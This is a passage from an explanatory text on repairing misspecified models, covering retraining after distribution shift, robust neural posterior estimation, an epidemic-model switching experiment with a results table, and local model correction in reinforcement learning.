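Retraining suits a lasting change, but engineers need to know what kind of change has occurred. After covariate shift, they can add new examples to the old ones. This doesn't work after concept shift, because the old labels would train the network to give wrong answers. If a new class has appeared, people need to recognise that the rejected inputs have something in common and label enough of them for the network to learn it.

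In simulation-based inference, the data that caused the alarm can guide the repair. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) restricts training to simulations that resemble the real observations, so that the network extrapolates less. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) adjusts the summary of the data, but only if an MMD test raises an alarm. The test's threshold prevents needless repairs, but in the paper's experiments it also left contamination uncorrected when it was too slight to trigger the alarm.

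Economic agents more often switch to another model on a list. An experiment by Chatha and colleagues shows how switching can help. They simulated epidemics in which people of all ages were equally susceptible, and others in which susceptibility varied by age. They then fitted a simple model that ignored age differences and a richer one that included them, in 1,000 trials of each kind.

| | Equal susceptibility | Susceptibility varies by age |
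|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, simple model | 0.100 | 0.273 |
| Prediction error, richer model | 0.121 | 0.141 |
| Simple model fails its own test | 1.4% | 49.5% |
| Bayes factor favours the correct model | 53.2% | 64.8% |
| Bayes factor favours the wrong model | 6.1% | 10.3% |

When age mattered, switching to the richer model roughly halved the average error. An analyst who waited for the simple model to fail its own test would have kept it about half the time. The Bayes factor detected the need to switch more often, but it favored the wrong model in one trial in ten. When age did not matter, an unnecessary switch raised the error by about a fifth. An analyst who suspects an age effect may therefore do better to start with the richer model than to wait for a test to reject the simple one.

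The wrong model can have the lowest prediction error. In another of their experiments, choosing by lowest error would have picked a model with the wrong transmission mechanism in 90 per cent of trials, because that model's narrow predictions kept its average error down.

Reinforcement learning allows a more local repair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a model as the probability of each next state given the current state and action, together with a reward function. Suppose a warehouse robot's model predicts that an aisle leads to the loading bay, but a fallen shelf blocks it. The prediction error shows which state and action the model has wrong. The robot can correct that prediction, keep the rest of its model and plan another route. Engineers can seldom correct a classifier this locally, because the weights it uses to recognize one class are also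 used for others.

This kind of repair also depends on what the robot tries. If someone opens a shorter aisle, the old route still works as predicted, so no alarm goes off. To find the shortcut, the robot has to explore occasionally even when its predictions are correct. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning researchers can usually vary the actions easily in a simulator, whereas econometricians mostly work with data from choices that others have already made. A robot in a real warehouse falls between the two, because it can explore, but each detour delays a delivery.
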